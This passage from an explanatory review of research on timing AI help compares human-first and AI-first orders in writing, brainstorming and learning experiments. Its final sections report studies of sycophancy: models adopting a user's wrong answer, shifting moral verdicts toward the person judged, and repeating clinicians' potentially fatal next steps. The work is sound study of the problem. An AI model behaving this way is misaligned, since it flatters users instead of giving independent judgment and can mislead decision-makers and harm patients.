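Late access had one clear advantage over no access. With 30 minutes, the two groups made about the same number of arguments, but the late group's were significantly less one-sided, as measured by the difference between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it. If every argument counted for one side or the other, the average essay written without a chatbot had 4.8 arguments on its main side and 0.35 on the other, while the average essay written with late access had 4.3 and 0.9.

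Drafts saved just before the chatbot appeared show how the late group's essays became less one-sided. Of the 48 people in that group, 15 made their essays less one-sided during the final 10 minutes. Eight of them had given only arguments against the offer and added about two each in favour, which the chatbot had also mentioned. One participant had decided and written the essay before asking the chatbot whether the city should accept. The chatbot listed pros and cons, and the participant added several of the pros. The throughout group's essays were also less one-sided than those of people without a chatbot, but mostly because they contained fewer arguments.

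Participants seem not to have noticed these effects, since their ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the access groups. A company that surveyed users to choose an order for this kind of work would probably conclude that the order made no difference.

### Later access or less access?

The late group had the chatbot for a third of the session, while the throughout group had it for all of it. If the late group did better, the reason may be that it had less time with the AI, rather than that it had the AI later. Comparing the late group with the early group is fairer because both had the chatbot for the same amount of time, so the amount of access cannot explain a difference between them. The early group scored 1.3 points below the late group with 30 minutes and 1.9 points above it with 10 minutes.

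However, early and late access also suit different tasks. The early group could ask the chatbot for summaries but lost access before it could ask for comments on a finished draft. The late group could get comments on a draft but had to read the documents without help. The group with access throughout could do both, and when given 30 minutes it scored about the same as the early group. This suggests that losing the chatbot was not the early group's main problem.

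In the 10-minute sessions, people with late access had a chatbot for about three minutes while they tried to finish an essay, and 38% of them said they made little or no use of it. The group's average score was lower than that of people who never had a chatbot, though not significantly. Some may have held back while they waited for help, and others may have spent time on the chatbot that they needed for writing.

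Late access only approximates the human-first order, because participants didn't have to finish a draft before the chatbot appeared. If they had, slow writers would have got the AI later than fast ones. The fixed sessions also hid any time the AI could have saved, because everyone had to stay until the time ran out. An employee with a passable essay after 12 minutes might move on to other work.

The scoring rewards the number of arguments and references, so a score is weak evidence of whether the council would have made a better decision. It also gives no credit for outside knowledge, which participants were told not to use. A real council member might know the company's record, and so would risk more by starting from the chatbot's view of the documents.

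### Three ideas before the AI

Qin and colleagues asked 60 people to think of reasons that supported a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of some illnesses. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the others only after saving three ideas of their own. Zhi and colleagues describe this second group as getting the model in the second half of the task, but access depended on the number of ideas saved, so there was no fixed halfway point.

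| | GPT-4 from the start | After three own ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas submitted | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Similarity to the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Seconds spent | 575 | 711 |
| Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Confidence in own creativity (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 5.3 |

The groups differed significantly in similarity but not in the number of ideas (*p* = 0.063). The ideas within each person's list were about equally varied in both groups. Qin and colleagues conclude that using the model from the start reduces originality, and recommend delaying access.

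The similarity result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. People in the delayed group wrote their first three ideas before seeing any AI text, so they could not have taken those ideas from it, and some difference between the groups was almost certain. The measure, as Qin and colleagues describe it, also grows with the number of suggestions a person receives. An idea that overlaps by 0.3 with each suggestion would score 0.6 if there were four suggestions and 0.9 if there were nine. People who had the model from the start may simply have asked it for more suggestions.

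The experiment shows that people who go first keep more of their own material, but not that the material is better. An idea can differ from the AI's suggestions without being original, since two people who avoid those suggestions can still think of the same obvious reason. An unusual reason can also be a bad one. No judges rated the quality of the ideas, and participants were told not to worry about whether their ideas were factual.

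The effects on how people felt are more convincing. Average confidence in their own creativity fell from 5.1 to 4.6 over the task among people who had the model from the start, but hardly changed in the delayed group. One early user said, "I didn't feel like I was writing the essay at all." The early group also gave the AI more of the credit. Qin and colleagues' statistical model links a greater sense of control to ownership, then to confidence, and then to more ideas. But participants rated these feelings after finishing, so having more ideas could equally have made them feel more confident.

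### Planning before the AI or revising after it

Stories that resemble one another will bother a magazine editor who receives hundreds of them, even if they may not bother the writers. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*. They passed short stories along a chain in which one contributor planned the story, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Some chains used only people, and others used only GPT-4 Turbo, another old model. In the rest, people filled one role and the AI filled the others.

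In this experiment, independent readers gave the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, the main measure of quality, and the all-human stories 4.35. But the AI's stories from any one prompt were much more alike, with a diversity score of 0.19 compared with 0.53 for the human stories. In two separate AI chains, for example, a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

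When a person planned the story and the AI then wrote and revised it, the final stories were more diverse than the AI's own and equally creative. When people revised the AI's story, diversity also increased, but creativity fell. Writing the first draft from an AI's plan added much less diversity than making the plan. This fits the idea that the earliest text determines much of what follows, even when a person writes the next stage in full.

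The lower creativity after human revision may have little to do with order, because the people who revised also produced the final text, and readers generally preferred the AI's writing. Diversity is also a flawed measure, because a story that ignores the prompt counts as very diverse. One person strayed from the prompt and described a young man sleeping on a bench, and readers gave that draft 3.75 for creativity. After the next person reinterpreted the scene as an AI's first conscious experience, the score rose to 5.75. Li and colleagues also didn't let the planners change what the AI wrote, so their experiment compares ways to divide the work more than ways to advise one person.

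In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026), 54 people in ten workshops listed the benefits and risks of a chatbot companion and of software for allocating donor kidneys. Given the choice, teams used AI less while coming up with ideas than while grouping them and choosing remedies, and they preferred to start exchanges with the AI themselves. AI assistance improved the assessments of the chatbot but did little for those of the kidney software, which required more expertise.

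Govers and colleagues advise designers to have AI offer hints instead of solutions in the early stage. Their workshops compared teams with and without AI but did not vary when teams started using it, so this advice is based largely on what teams did and liked. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people made the best decisions with the designs they liked least, so preferences may be a poor guide here too.

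When people consult an AI is also a separate choice from who leads the exchange. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) tested four ways of generating ideas with a model. Only one produced significantly better ideas than the control condition after correction for multiple comparisons, and in that one the model led the exchange. A designer could therefore let people think first and still have the AI ask the questions afterwards.

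### The order swap in the MIT essay study

The best-known experiment on AI and writing is weak evidence about the effects of order. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write three essays over several months. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, reprinted from Nature, the participants were students who had 20 minutes to answer questions such as whether we should always think before we speak. They wore caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity, and the researchers used the recordings to estimate how strongly different regions were connected.

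Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. Kosmyna and colleagues report that the former ChatGPT users showed reduced brain connectivity in two frequency bands, which they interpret as under-engagement. Those who had first written unaided showed better recall and more widespread brain activity. These results may suggest that people should think for themselves before turning to AI, but they don't establish it.

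But the two groups used different tools in the fourth session, so any difference between them could come from the order, the tool they had that day, or both. The former ChatGPT users also had less practice at writing without help than people who had done so three times. And everyone returned to a topic they had already written about. That may draw on different mental resources from writing about a new topic, the neuroscientist Adam Green told Nature in the article that Scientific American reprinted.

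Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that the design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also found that the original paper contradicts itself about the swap. Its results section reports that the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the other group, but its discussion reports the opposite. Better recall is the main behavioural sign that writing unaided first had helped, so the experiment cannot support that claim until the researchers resolve the contradiction.

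The brain recordings have problems too. Stanković and colleagues point out that a "significant connection" in the paper is one that was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer of them did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses without explaining clearly how they corrected for running so many. Kosmyna told Nature that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can reflect either deeper engagement or inefficient thinking.

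Another limitation, according to the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, is that the researchers did not separate coming up with ideas from writing them down. They therefore cannot tell whether ChatGPT mattered most at the start of an essay or later. Kosmyna suggested in the same interview that the timing of AI use might matter. To test this by switching participants' tools, researchers would also need some participants to keep their original tool when they return to an old topic, as Stanković and colleagues recommend.

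## Experiments on what people learn

Zhi and colleagues found that in the longer sessions of the council task, people who had a chatbot throughout remembered less of what they had read. For someone who trains junior doctors or teaches mathematics, this can matter more than the quality of the essay. Psychologists distinguish learning, which is what a person can do later, from performance on the task at hand. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments repeatedly show that AI help can raise performance while later unaided ability stays flat or falls, and that the outcome depends heavily on how the help works.

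Researchers test people three times to measure both how well they perform with AI and what they learn. A pre-test without AI measures what they already know, an assisted task measures their performance with help, and a post-test without AI measures what they have kept. The questions change each time but rely on the same ideas, so people can't pass by remembering an answer. A comparison group goes through the same steps without AI, because practice alone teaches people something. Some experiments skip the pre-test and rely on random assignment to make the groups equal at the start. All of these experiments study people gaining a skill, so they don't show whether using AI makes people lose one they already have, as may have happened to some working endoscopists.

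### Why trying first should help

*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) summarises VanLehn's theory that people learn mainly when they get stuck. A student who can't find the next step has to repair a gap in their method, and the repair may work for other problems too. VanLehn and others found that students learned most from human tutors' explanations that came after they had got stuck. A student who has just failed knows which step is missing and can look for it in the explanation.

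Research on pretesting supports this. People who guess an answer before hearing it tend to remember it better, even if they guessed wrong. Kapur's work on *productive failure* applies the same idea to whole lessons, in which students struggle with a problem before the teacher explains the method. Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) write in *Access Timing as Scaffolding* that the struggle may bring useful knowledge to mind, and that this outweighs the extra mental effort as long as students don't give up.

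Confusion can help students learn when they resolve it, but it does harm when it drags on into frustration or boredom. Tutors therefore face what Koedinger and Aleven call the assistance dilemma, in which too little help leaves students stuck and too much leaves them nothing to work out. The human-first order looks like a reasonable compromise, and one would expect people to learn more from it than from the AI-first order.

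### Choosing between two meals

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn anything from AI advice on quick decisions. Online participants chose which of two meals had more of a given nutrient (fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate). Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Eight facts came up three times each with different meals, as a pre-test, an assisted question and a post-test. The 24 questions appeared in random order, and the median participant finished in six minutes.

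Each experiment compared a simulated AI, called the Meal Assistant, with two kinds of feedback that involved no AI. *Bare feedback* told people after they answered whether they were right. *Explained feedback* also gave them the relevant fact. Every participant worked with all three designs, on different facts. The Meal Assistant changed from one experiment to the next:

- *AI-first* (251 people): a recommendation and an explanation appeared with the question.
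- *Human-first* (268 people): the recommendation and explanation appeared after people had answered.
- *Explanation only* (221 people): people saw the relevant fact before answering, but no recommendation.

Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as *normalised change*, which takes into account how much room a person had to improve:

normalised change = (after − before) / (1 − before) if the score rises

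normalised change = (after − before) / before if the score falls

The value is 0 if the score stays the same. A rise from 50% to 75% closes half the gap to a perfect score, which gives 0.5. A fall from 50% to 25% loses half the original score, which gives −0.5. The "after" score is the score on the assisted questions when measuring performance, and the post-test score when measuring learning.

| AI design | Performance: AI | Bare feedback | Explained feedback | Learning: AI | Bare feedback | Explained feedback |
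|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.158 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Human-first | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.178 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.144 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three AI designs helped people choose better while the AI was there, but people learned no more from the AI-first and human-first designs than from bare feedback. Gajos and Mamykina had expected people to learn from the human-first order, but learning scores were slightly lower with it than with bare feedback, though not significantly. Only the explanation without a recommendation improved both performance and learning, and people learned about as much from it as from explained feedback. Gajos and Mamykina found the same result when they repeated that experiment with new participants.

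A learning score above zero does not by itself show that people learned. Eight facts were shared among three designs, so each person answered fewer than three questions per design on each test. With so few questions, the score tends to come out positive by chance. For example, someone who gets 70% of questions right and learns nothing would average about 0.08 with two questions before and two after, because a lucky rise from one right answer to two counts as 1, while a fall from two to one counts as only −0.5. Chance raises the score for bare feedback in the same way, so bare feedback is the right baseline.

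Gajos and Mamykina also tested AI-first and human-first in separate experiments, without randomly assigning people to one or the other, so the difference between 0.206 and 0.121 doesn't show that people learn less when they answer first. But it does make a large advantage for answering first unlikely on this task.

The explanation-only design probably worked because people had to do something with the explanation. Someone who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat still has to find the avocado and draw the conclusion, whereas a recommendation lets them skip both steps. Gajos and Mamykina took the idea from navigation research, in which people given a map of their position found their way equally well with or without turn arrows, but learned more about the route without the arrows. People who enjoy mental effort (those high in need for cognition) learned more from the design,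 with a learning score of 0.388 compared with 0.255 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly with either kind of feedback.

The Meal Assistant was always right, although the instructions warned that it might not be. That makes the lack of learning in the AI-first and human-first designs more striking, but the experiment doesn't show what people would learn from a wrong explanation. The post-test came within minutes, so nobody knows whether the learning lasted. The decisions were also trivial, and with only two meals to choose from, the relevant fact nearly reveals the answer. A doctor choosing among many treatments would need an explanation that covers the ones she has in mind, and the software would have to predict which those are.

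### Mathematics problems

Trying first did help in mathematics practice. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, tested about 1,200 online participants on problems like those in the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Half tried each practice problem before seeing the correct answer, and the rest saw the answer first and then did the problem. In each half, some people saw only the answer, some also saw an explanation by GPT-4, and some also saw one by a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had told to teach simple strategies, such as making up a convenient value for an unknown number. Participants did two practice problems, a one-minute game and then two test problems without help, according to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*.

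*LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic fields, gives approximate scores for the six groups:

| What people saw | Answer first: practice | Answer first: test | Own attempt first: practice | Own attempt first: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 85–90% | 50–52% | 30–35% | 52–55% |
| GPT-4 explanation | 85–90% | 50–55% | 35–40% | 65–70% |
| Customised explanation | 85–90% | 55–60% | 35–40% | 65–70% |

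People who saw the answer first naturally did far better in practice, but no better on the test. Trying first made little difference for people who then saw only the answer, but it raised test scores by roughly 10 to 15 points for those who also got an explanation. The explanations helped much more after an attempt than before one, which is consistent with VanLehn's finding about human tutors.

Kumar and colleagues also tested explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People learned less from these than from correct explanations, but more than from the correct answer alone. Perhaps people can learn a sound method from an explanation even when its arithmetic is wrong. If so, an AI's mistakes may do less harm to a student's learning than to a doctor's diagnosis, where the final answer is what matters.

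These results conflict with the meal experiments less than they seem to. People who got explained feedback about the meals also answered before reading the explanation, and they had the highest learning score of any group. The human-first group read the same explanations after answering but did no better than with bare feedback. Both groups answered on their own first, so the difference must come from what happened after they answered.

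People may need to find out whether they were right in order to learn. They did with explained feedback, but the Meal Assistant only gave advice, which they could accept or reject without finding out. In the mathematics experiment, people who tried first also learned the correct answer for certain, so this was closer to explained feedback than to the human-first order. Gajos and Mamykina suggest other reasons, such as that people read feedback on their own answer more carefully than optional advice, or that they take an explanation more seriously when they think a human expert wrote it.

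The type of task may matter too, because failing a mathematics problem can show people which step they are missing, while a wrong guess about a meal shows only that they didn't know one fact. No experiment has yet separated these explanations. If people learn more when they are certain of the correct answer, a hospital that wants its radiologists to learn should send them confirmed diagnoses with reasons, because a second opinion from software doesn't settle who was right.

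The mathematics experiment was also narrow. It used only four types of problem, and people had to remember a method for about a minute. Those who saw the answer first had nothing left to solve, whereas a doctor who sees an AI's recommendation still has to judge it. The experiment may therefore overstate how much learning people lose under an ordinary AI-first design.

### Answers, hints and explanations

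The best-known trial of AI in schools compared kinds of help rather than the order in which students and AI worked. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), since published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, studied mathematics practice with GPT-4. Nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutor version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI.

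KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test. Students with a tutor version of it solved 127% more practice problems correctly and did about as well on the test as those without AI. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students tried to use the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

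The hints removed the harm, but the huge improvement in performance during practice brought no extra learning. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor would not give them answers. Order can't explain the difference between the two chatbots, because students could consult either one whenever they liked.

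The problem with chatbots that give answers persists with newer models. In an experiment with 354 people in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions so it could supply the right answer at once, and they removed it without warning after the 12 problems. On three more problems, people who had used it did worse and were less persistent than those who had practised alone. The surprise may explain part of this, since people who have just lost a tool may be annoyed as well as unprepared.

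#### Programmers learning a library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss among adults who program regularly. The study gave 52 people up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them that runs several operations at once. Half had an assistant running GPT-4o that could write complete, correct code for both tasks. The assistant was therefore more reliable than people working alone, since four of the 26 without it didn't finish the second task.

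Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The assisted group averaged 50% and the unaided group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People who worked alone had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which is the kind of impasse VanLehn describes. The assisted group also didn't finish the task significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

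The average doesn't show how differently people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the assisted programmers into six patterns of use. Twelve relied on the AI to write or debug their code, and the average quiz scores for their three patterns ranged from 24% to 39%. The other twelve asked for explanations or asked only about concepts. Their average, weighted by the size of each pattern, was about 69%, roughly the same as for people who had no AI.

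Order doesn't seem to explain these differences. The two people who had the AI write the code first and then questioned it until they understood the code had the highest average, 86%. Seven people who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Groups this small are weak evidence, and more motivated or more able programmers may have chosen the habits that went with higher scores. Still, some people clearly can learn after seeing the AI's answer first, if they then study it.

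#### When AI access increases learning

In one recent trial, students with access to AI learned more than students without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use any AI tool, and about 70% of them did. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students without access scored 56.3%, and students with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the difference was 3.9 points.

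As in the programming experiment, what students asked the AI to do seems to have mattered. Most of those who used it had it explain things. The few who had it write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but not a week later, when they wrote without it. These students also chose how to use the AI, so the comparison is only suggestive.

This trial probably turned out differently from the Turkish one because the AI took over a different part of the work. The mathematics test measured problem solving, which students don't practise when they get the solution from a chatbot. Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge of the topic, much of which came from reading and searching. Students with AI spent a larger share of their time on those activities and a smaller share on writing. Someone choosing an order for trainees should therefore have them try the step they need to practise before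 the AI helps with it.

### Tutors that wait for an attempt

Two trials from 2026 tested AI help that comes mainly after a student has struggled. Rotter and colleagues gave 105 university students three short texts about social media and self-image, each with three multiple-choice questions. One group could use a chatbot throughout, a second had no chatbot, and a third could use it only when a program unlocked it. The researchers had trained the program on simulated students, rewarding it for allowing access after failed attempts and penalizing it for allowing access too early. After a drawing game, everyone answered similar questions without AI.

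| | Chatbot always | Chatbot when unlocked | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided test score (out of 8) | 4.03 | 5.11 | 5.25 |
| Own answers judged correctly as right or wrong (out of 8) | 5.17 | 5.95 | 5.84 |
| Requests to the chatbot | 11.3 | 2.5 | 0 |

Students with timed access scored significantly higher than those with constant access and were better at telling which of their answers were right. But they did no better than students who never had the chatbot. Rotter and colleagues write in their abstract that timed access is better than withholding AI. Their evidence is that the timed group made fewer mistakes and worked slightly faster during practice, but neither difference was significant after they adjusted for gender.

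The timed group also used the chatbot much less, so, as in the council task, the experiment can't separate the effect of getting help later from the effect of getting less of it. The experimenter strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot whenever they could, which may have made constant access more harmful than it would normally be. Everyone in a workshop session had the same kind of access, and there were only nine sessions, so one session with tired or distracted students could have affected the result.

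In the other, far larger trial, Oreopoulos and colleagues gave more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee a mathematics practice program, which included an AI tutor for a randomly chosen half. The tutor avoided giving direct answers and walked pupils through the steps when they made mistakes. Some pupils also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. This gave them a reason to understand the help, because a copied answer would not get them through the next question.

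Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. A week later, the clearest gain was among pupils who had been required to get three answers right in a row. Among these pupils, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher than those without on the first type of exercise they had practised, a marginally significant difference. There was no difference on the equivalent exercise they had not practised. Pupils without the tutor had the same exercises and could see worked solutions, so the trial measures the effect of adding the AI to practice, not the effect of trying first.

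A tutor can also ask students to explain their reasoning after they answer. *Practice Less, Explain More* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of practising calculus for an hour. Students who explained their reasoning in their own words, with feedback from a language model, scored about the same on the final test as the others. On new problems that lacked the information needed for an answer, their explanations scored 11.9 points higher than the control group's, but these students were not significantly better at choosing the right option.

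### Study modes in chatbots

Chatbot companies now offer settings that resemble the hint-giving tutor. OpenAI's Study Mode, Google's Guided Learning and Anthropic's Learning Mode are meant to guide users through a problem with questions and smaller steps. This encourages people to try the problem themselves but doesn't guarantee that they will. *TeachLM* (2025) describes informal tests of all three, in which the chatbots sometimes gave answers away and handled confusion badly. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

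Two companies have run randomised trials of their own products. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports early results from more than 300 college students who prepared for exams in two subjects. In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than students who used ordinary online resources without AI. In neuroscience, the two groups' scores did not clearly differ, though technical problems reduced the time some students spent with study mode.

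Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 secondary school students in Sierra Leone. Researchers asked teachers to use Gemini's Guided Learning in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Guided Learning raised results by 0.258 standard deviations, a larger gain than the Turkish students got from their hint-giving tutor. However, the Sierra Leonean students had up to 12 hours and the Turkish students had only four sessions, so the extra time could explain the larger gain.

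Neither trial shows that holding back the answer is what helped. OpenAI's comparison group had no AI, and Google's main result is the effect of adding Guided Learning to lessons. To isolate the effect of a study mode, researchers would have to compare it with the same company's ordinary chatbot and test both groups later without AI.

Even if holding back the answer helps, students have to leave the setting on. When study mode launched, users could switch back to standard ChatGPT at any time and neither parents nor schools could lock the setting, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning*. Many people find a quick answer hard to resist. In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did in the next pilot, after stricter warnings.

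## Deciding in conversation with a chatbot

A chatbot's reply depends on what the radiologist types, whereas a heatmap on an X-ray looks the same whatever she thinks of the film. If she opens with "I think this lung is clear", sycophancy may bias the reply towards her view. Deciding on her own answer first keeps the AI from influencing her judgement, but telling the AI that answer can make its opinion less independent.

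### What agreement is worth

In the earlier example, a person is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases and an AI in 85%, with independent errors. If the AI answers without knowing the person's view, the two agree in 64 cases out of 100 and are right in 59.5 of those 64. When the AI agrees, the person can therefore be 93% sure of the answer.

Now suppose the chatbot sees the person's answer first and adopts it in half the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. The two then agree in 82 cases and are right in 64.75 of them, or 79%. On the screen, this looks the same as agreement between independent answers, but it raises the person's chance of being right by only nine points instead of 23. The chatbot also points out only half of the 25.5 mistakes it could have corrected.

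In general, agreement multiplies the odds that the person is right by

(*q* + (1 − *q*)*c*) / ((1 − *q*) + *qc*)

where *q* is the AI's accuracy on its own and *c* is the share of disagreements that it turns into agreement. With *q* at 85%, the odds rise 5.7-fold when *c* is 0, 1.6-fold when *c* is one half, and not at all when *c* is 1. Disagreement keeps its value in this example. The AI is right in 71% of the cases where it disagrees, with or without the shift, but it disagrees half as often.

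Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, extend the argument to a whole conversation. Imagine a perfectly rational user who states a hypothesis and gets back examples that the chatbot chose to fit it. If the user takes them for a fair sample, each example makes the hypothesis look more likely. Averaged over many such users, however, beliefs get no closer to the truth:

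E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

Here *p*(*h* | *d*₀) is the probability that users give a hypothesis *h* after seeing initial data *d*₀, and *d*₁ is the chatbot's example. The result assumes that users state each hypothesis in proportion to how likely they think it is. The example then gives users no information about the world, because it depends only on the hypothesis they typed.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was simply "even numbers", but the sequence invites narrower guesses, such as "numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, people stated a guess, rated their confidence and got another sequence from GPT-5.1. Four of the five versions of the chatbot compared as follows:

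| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as the one that looked for confirmation. People who were shown sequences unrelated to their guess found the rule five times as often. Most of them still failed, but their confidence fell, as it should have. Everyone stated a guess first, so the differences come from what the chatbot did with the guess, not the order. The puzzle took about five minutes and had no stakes, so the effect may differ in size for a diagnosis or a business decision.

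### How far models shift

Wang and others (2025), cited by Batista and Griffiths, tested how models respond when a user suggests a wrong answer with a sentence such as "I believe the answer is X". The models agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that reported rates also vary with the kind of interaction.

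Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured the shift in eleven newer models. They took conversations in which a model had already judged whether someone in a short story had acted wrongly, added one sentence from the user, and asked for the verdict again. They then replayed the same conversation without the sentence, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. Some sentences stated the opposite view fairly confidently. Others only expressed mild doubt. The figures for four of the models show how differently they respond:

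| Model | Extra changes after an opposing view (points) | Extra changes after mild doubt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A buyer who tested these models with only one kind of sentence would rank them wrongly for the other. Averages also hide large differences between stories. An opposing view had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own repeated verdicts were split than on stories where they were unanimous. Sonnet 5 changed its verdict almost every time on the ten stories where its verdicts were most evenly split. People probably want a second opinion most on cases like these. The opposing view hardly affected Claude Opus 5 on any story.

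Changing an answer after a user objects can make it better or worse. On arithmetic problems, Sonnet 4.6 often wrote out the calculation again when the user objected, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without any new working, and after an opposing opinion it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Nine of the eleven models ran without extended reasoning and might change their answers less with it.

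In all these conversations, the model answered before the user expressed a view. Getting the AI's answer first therefore doesn't guarantee that its later answers will be independent of the user's view. The model may change a correct answer if the user argues with it.

A chatbot's verdict can also change simply because the user is the person being judged. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of personal conflicts with their replies to the person who described the conflict. The most common change was from saying that the person was in the wrong to saying that they were not.

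### When the doctor is wrong

In the GPT-4 trial, the AI's list of diagnoses overlapped heavily with the doctor's when the AI had seen the doctor's answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* examines what happens when a clinician's answers are bad. The researchers ran 61 published case reports 20 times each through 21 versions of eight models, all of which now have successors. They gave the model the case alone, the case with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, or the case with misleading input that left out the right diagnosis and recommended poor next steps. They instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician.

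With misleading input, the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on the model's list 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The rate fell by 29.8 points for GPT-4o and barely changed for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it fell by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points on the higher reasoning settings.

Models also repeated misleading next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these in at least one of its 20 runs. Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%. A doctor would find this repetition harder to spot than open agreement, because her own suggestion comes back as part of what looks like an independent analysis.

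Misleading input from the clinician cut GPT-5's rate of listing the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had smaller losses. These losses disappeared when the researchers added a statement to the input that began "I am not confident in my reasoning". With the statement added, all three models still benefited from expert input. However, it made GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash little or no more likely to put the right diagnosis first, and it did not consistently reduce how many of the potentially fatal steps GPT-5 repeated.

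Doctors who are wrong often don't know it, so adding the statement only when they feel unsure would help little. The statement didn't reduce the benefit of expert input, so a hospital could have its software add it to every message.

The researchers also had simulated clinicians argue with the models. GPT-4o switched from a right diagnosis in 97% of runs when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, while GPT-5 with reasoning switched in only 6 to 7%. But when the model was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, GPT-5 switched in only 26 to 28% of runs, while GPT-4o always did. A long discussion with GPT-5 would therefore seldom change its diagnosis, whether right or wrong. The researchers suggest treating models of this kind as a separate second opinion instead of a partner in discussion.

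### Separate answers, then a comparison

A person can keep their answer and the model's independent by first writing down their own answer and reasons outside the chat. They then give the model the facts in a new conversation, with a neutral question and no hint of what they think. Finally, they compare the two answers and concentrate on the differences.

The clinical study recommends part of this procedure for models whose answers shift readily toward a clinician's view. It advises getting the model's diagnoses before typing in one's own. This keeps the doctor's view from influencing the model's answer, but a doctor who hasn't yet formed a view is then working AI-first. Writing down her diagnosis before she asks also keeps the model's answer from influencing her initial judgment.

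Many of the human-first trials in radiology in effect tested separate answers, because the software could not receive the doctor's answer. They also show the main drawback, which is that people may then ignore good advice, as the veterinary radiologists usually did.

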